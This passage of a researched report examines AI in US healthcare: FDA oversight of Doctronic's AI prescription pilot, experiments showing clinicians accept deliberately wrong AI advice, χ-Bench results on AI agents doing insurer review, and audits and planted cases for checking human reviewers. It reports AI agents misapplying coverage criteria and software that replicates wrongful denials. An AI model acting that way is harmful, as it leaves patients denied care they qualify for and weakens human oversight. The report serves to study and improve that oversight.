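Doctronic might argue that the pharmacist is a health professional who can question any renewal. But the pharmacist receives a prescription marked as AI-generated, and can't review the reasons for it unless Doctronic also sends the patient's answers and the guideline it applied. Nolla's app has a further problem, because software that scores acne from photographs probably counts as analysing medical images.

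Software that fails the conditions can't use this exemption, but that alone doesn't make it illegal or prove that it is a device. The FDA states in its summary, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), that its existing digital health policies still apply to device software intended for patients. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states. Some experts told AP that the company has moved into an area the FDA regulates.

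### What the FDA has done about Utah

The FDA has taken no public action against the pilot. In January it declined to comment to Politico, saying the issue was outside its purview. In July a spokesperson told AP that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

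The agency's first answer is hard to reconcile with its own guidance. The agency does not regulate doctors' decisions, but software that decides on treatment can be a device, and Boyd himself described the products as "devices — maybe you could call them devices — that are purporting to practice medicine". Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might leave the matter to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might later require authorisation.

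There is a case for delaying a full federal review while the pilot is small and doctors approve each renewal, because one state can learn from the pilot and the review might take longer than the pilot. That case weakens as Doctronic seeks approval in other states and doctors stop approving each renewal, because each state would then be relying on its own interpretation of one company's data.

The uncertainty is also a risk for the companies. Holland & Knight point out that Utah's agreements waive only state enforcement. Federal law requires a prescription for these drugs, whatever Utah decides about who may issue one. If the FDA later concluded that Doctronic's software was an unauthorised device, the state's waiver would not protect the company, though good results in Utah would help it apply for authorisation.

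## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's wrong advice

Utah relies on doctors to notice when Doctronic's chatbot recommends a renewal it shouldn't, and insurers say their physicians provide a similar check on claims software. Researchers can test how well people catch such mistakes by giving them advice with known errors. They usually recruit clinicians and use written cases or stored images, which let them control the advice and know the right answer.

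### Deliberate errors in the advice

Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to judge their output critically. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could use their usual references and choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

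Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group put the right diagnosis at the top of the list in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. The second group received wrong advice on only three of the six cases, so the effect on those cases was probably larger. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the second group put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice.

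No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. Some of the gap may exist because the second group missed out on correct advice. But the training clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from being misled. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people overseeing high-risk software are expected to remain aware of automation bias, and these doctors had more preparation for that than most claims reviewers are likely to get.

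The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms far less accurately when an AI's suggestion was wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

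Wrong labels can also distort treatment. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom software had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. They also judged the drug more effective in those patients. Their attitude to AI and how reliable they thought it was made no difference. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment mostly with nurses, participants trusted the incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them, which suggests that reviewers can approve a recommendation they doubt.

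Some experts are better at resisting wrong advice. The same article contrasts its nurses with 223 dermatologists in an earlier study, who relied little on AI advice and more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI. They changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the experts accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice, and the figure is not directly comparable with the mammogram results.

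### When advice helps, and when the pair does worse

Good advice can correct many more mistakes than it causes. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors made 1,300 assessments of ear images before and after seeing the software's answer. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. When they initially disagreed with the software, they were right 96% of the time if they then accepted its answer and 32% of the time if they rejected it.

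Language models have also helped with treatment decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial led by Ethan Goh of Stanford, physicians planned care for patients in written cases with or without GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, reports that 92 physicians worked on five cases, and that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. Physicians using GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

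Such decisions depend on the patient's circumstances and preferences as well as the disease. A patient with a 2-centimetre lump in the lung may need an immediate biopsy if they are unlikely to come back, or a later scan if they are reluctant to have an invasive procedure. An insurer's reviewer who checks only whether the lump meets a size criterion could miss both considerations.

An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave 50 physicians diagnostic cases. Physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so adding a doctor apparently made the result worse.

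A competent doctor using software can still do worse than the software alone. Suppose the software is right in 90 of 100 cases and the doctor would be right in 75 on her own. She corrects 4 of the software's 10 errors but replaces 9 of its 90 correct answers with wrong ones. Together they get 85 right, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the software. To beat the software, she must correct more of its answers than she spoils. Because it gives nine correct answers for every wrong one, spoiling even a small fraction of the correct ones can cancel out all her corrections.

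If the software is weak, accepting too many of its suggestions is the bigger danger. In the mammogram experiment, the suggestions in the last 40 cases were right 70% of the time. If the readers' accuracy figures apply to those cases, the least experienced readers rated about 62% of them correctly, which is worse than the suggestions alone, and the very experienced readers rated about 71% correctly.

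*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 designed to work better with doctors. It compared its own assessment with the doctor's, listed where they disagreed and criticised both. The 70 US doctors in the trial scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the system, depending on whether they or the system answered first. The system alone averaged 87%, not significantly more than the doctors who used it. It particularly reduced the number of very low scores, but when doctors answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps still fell in 8% of cases after they consulted it.

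### How far this applies to insurance reviewers

No comparable experiment appears to have been done on the people who review denials. In January 2026, Michelle Mello and three Stanford colleagues wrote in *Health Affairs* that "no studies have compared rates of denials or wrongful denials" with and without AI. The quotation comes from the Becker's article *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*.

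Most differences between an insurance reviewer's job and these experiments make errors harder to catch on the job. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still missed many errors. A former EviCore physician described four minutes per decision, and Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged 1.2 seconds, too little time for a reviewer's skill to matter.

The researchers in these trials didn't punish doctors for disagreeing with the software, but naviHealth's care coordinators reportedly risked discipline if stays ran too far from the predicted length. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, a summary of the *Health Affairs* article, says insurers' reviewers may be ineffective partly because they lack time, expertise and incentives. The *Health Affairs* article also raises the concern that reading an AI-generated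 summary first will influence how a reviewer judges the rest of the file.

How often the machine is wrong also matters. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases, so an attentive doctor had a fair chance of becoming suspicious. If an insurer's software is wrong in one case out of 20, a reviewer may see many correct recommendations in a row and stop checking, as the mammogram readers may have done after 10 correct suggestions.

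Insurance reviewers have one advantage over the doctors in these trials, because many coverage criteria are written down, while a diagnosis requires weighing uncertain evidence. It is fairly easy, for example, to check whether a patient has had six weeks of physiotherapy. A nurse with ten minutes, the whole record and a clear criterion might well catch more errors than the doctors did, but a physician with seconds per file and a target to meet would almost certainly catch fewer.

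### How well AI agents do the reviewer's work

The *χ-Bench* tests show that in the spring of 2026 AI agents were far from able to do the whole job themselves, as an insurer might prefer if people make poor reviewers. On the insurer's side, the agent must receive a request, check the plan's policy, send the case through nurse and physician review, and issue a decision. One task concerns genetic sequencing for a patient with suspected hereditary breast cancer.

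Chen and colleagues gave each model 25 of these tasks and let it try each one three times. The table shows their percentages as counts for four models, each running in its own developer's software.

| Model | Successful attempts, out of 75 | Tasks completed all three times, out of 25 | Tasks never completed, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 10 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 4 | 12 |
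| GPT-5.5 | 24 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 2 | 18 |

On all but one task, Claude Opus 4.6 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt, so an insurer could learn which kinds of request not to give it. GPT-5.5 completed nine of the tasks on some attempts but not others, so success on one request would be a poor predictor of success on the next, even if the two were identical.

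The agents did worse when they had many cases to handle at once. When GPT-5.5 had all 25 insurer cases in a single session, its success rate fell from 32% to under 3% because it opened many files and finished few. An insurer could avoid this by starting a new session for each case. When one agent represented the doctor and another the insurer, none of their 23 cases passed every check, and the agents never requested a peer-to-peer call in the five cases that needed one. These failures would be harder to fix than the drop caused by combining cases in one session.

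The whole benchmark, including the doctors' side and long-term care, produced 5,886 failed attempts. In 35.4% of them, the agent made an error of clinical or procedural judgement, typically by applying the criteria wrongly even though it had the relevant evidence. It misread the written policy in 13.2% and never took a required final step in 23.3%. Most of the rest involved agents that got stuck or used the software incorrectly. Invented facts caused only 0.8% of the failures.

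A supervisor would easily notice an unfinished case. The other failures are more dangerous, because a denial can cite real records and the right policy and still reach the wrong conclusion. Checking that every quoted fact appears in the file would catch invented facts but not a wrong conclusion, so the reviewer has to apply the policy's criterion herself.

An attempt counts as a success only if every required step and document passes, so some failed attempts may still have reached the right coverage decision. An AI model did part of the grading, and when a different model regraded Opus 4.6's attempts, the overall score fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested skilled people on every task, so nobody knows how many an experienced nurse would pass under the same rules.

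### Software that learns from wrongful denials

Reading policies better won't help if software repeats the mistakes in past decisions, as Cohere's program and nH Predict may do. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues warn of this risk in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026), a summary of their study. Mello told KFF Health News that AI could "replicate a bad human system".

Suppose an insurer received 1,000 requests for a treatment and refused 300, including 100 that met its own criteria. A program that copied those decisions perfectly would refuse the same 100 patients, but it would score 100% accuracy when tested against the insurer's records. The test would reveal the mistakes only if qualified reviewers first reread the old files, without seeing the original decisions, and corrected the records.

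Programs that predict whether appeals will succeed carry a related risk. If an insurer has usually rejected appeals from a certain group of patients, the program will predict that new appeals from them will fail. The insurer then has a reason to keep refusing, and each refusal adds another example to the data. Staff can also reinforce errors by accepting them, because some models learn from the outputs that users approve.

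Missing data causes a different problem. Stanford Health Policy notes that tools for deciding when a patient can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on whether anyone at home can help. Even a program trained on flawless decisions would make mistakes if those decisions depended on information missing from its data.

The Stanford study analyses other research and the team's ethical assessments of tools that help doctors at Stanford's hospitals submit requests. It did not measure how many wrongful denials any insurer's program had copied. Mello and colleagues also see benefits in automatic approval, since Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023.

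### Ways to make human review more reliable

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of research at the university, reports that people deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first. Even physicians did this, especially when the model's explanation came first. Reviewers could therefore record their own judgement before they see the software's.

Everett and colleagues compared doctors who saw the AI's answer first with doctors who recorded their own judgement first, and found no significant difference in the overall score. But doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This is compatible with the Columbia finding because the AI in this trial was usually right, so deferring to it usually helped. Recording a judgement first protects against wrong advice but makes people less ready to follow some good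 advice. That trade-off is reasonable for denials, where the reviewer's main job is to catch the wrong ones.

The software must also reach its answer independently. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who went first typed their diagnoses into the system before it gave its own. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Such agreement would give a reviewer false confidence. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document-review tool that makes reviewers finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's. Its developers demonstrated the tool on one academic paper and did not test whether reviewers caught more errors.

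Explanations have a weaker record of helping people catch wrong advice. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation supports a particular verdict, so showing reviewers the relevant pages without a verdict might work better. The software could list the evidence for and against each criterion and leave the conclusion blank. It might still miss an important letter, so reviewers would also need the full file.

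Mello and colleagues want to go further and require insurers to attest, for complex requests, that a medical professional assessed the file without an AI-written summary or a recommendation to deny. This would remove the source of the bias but also lose much of the time the software saves, a tradeoff they accept.

There is some direct evidence that warnings help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians trained in AI. ChatGPT's advice again contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (uncertainty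 range 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most promising result for a busy insurer, because the warning shows reviewers where to focus. But other models may spot a planted error more easily than a natural one, especially if they share ChatGPT's weaknesses. A green light on a wrong denial could also make the reviewer less careful than no light at all. Because the doctors saw both kinds of information together, the trial can't show which one helped.

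A minimum review time would stop reviewers from signing 50 denials in ten seconds. It wouldn't ensure careful reading, since a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else, and the doctors in Pakistan made mistakes even with 12.5 minutes per case. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change how often automation bias occurred (about 7%), but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. A time requirement is therefore best set as a minimum that increases with the length of the record.

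None of these trials tested whether planted cases or random audits improve insurance reviews, but both would measure how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations, where insurers now merely assert that they do. An insurer could add fictitious requests that clearly meet its criteria, each with a recommendation to deny. If 100 reviewers each received two in one week and together caught 120 of the 200, the insurer would know that reviewers were missing 40% of such errors. The fakes would have to be realistic, because reviewers who recognised them would be careful only with those.

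Audits use real files, so they also reveal errors that nobody thought to plant. If independent clinicians reread 400 randomly chosen denials and found 40 wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 7% and 13%. The auditors should not see the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, or they may make the same mistake. They should check both denials and approvals, because reviewers who know that only one kind of decision is audited have a reason to always choose the other. The audits could also record how long each reviewer spent on the denied files. Mello's team calls this the more relevant figure and says insurers have not shared it.
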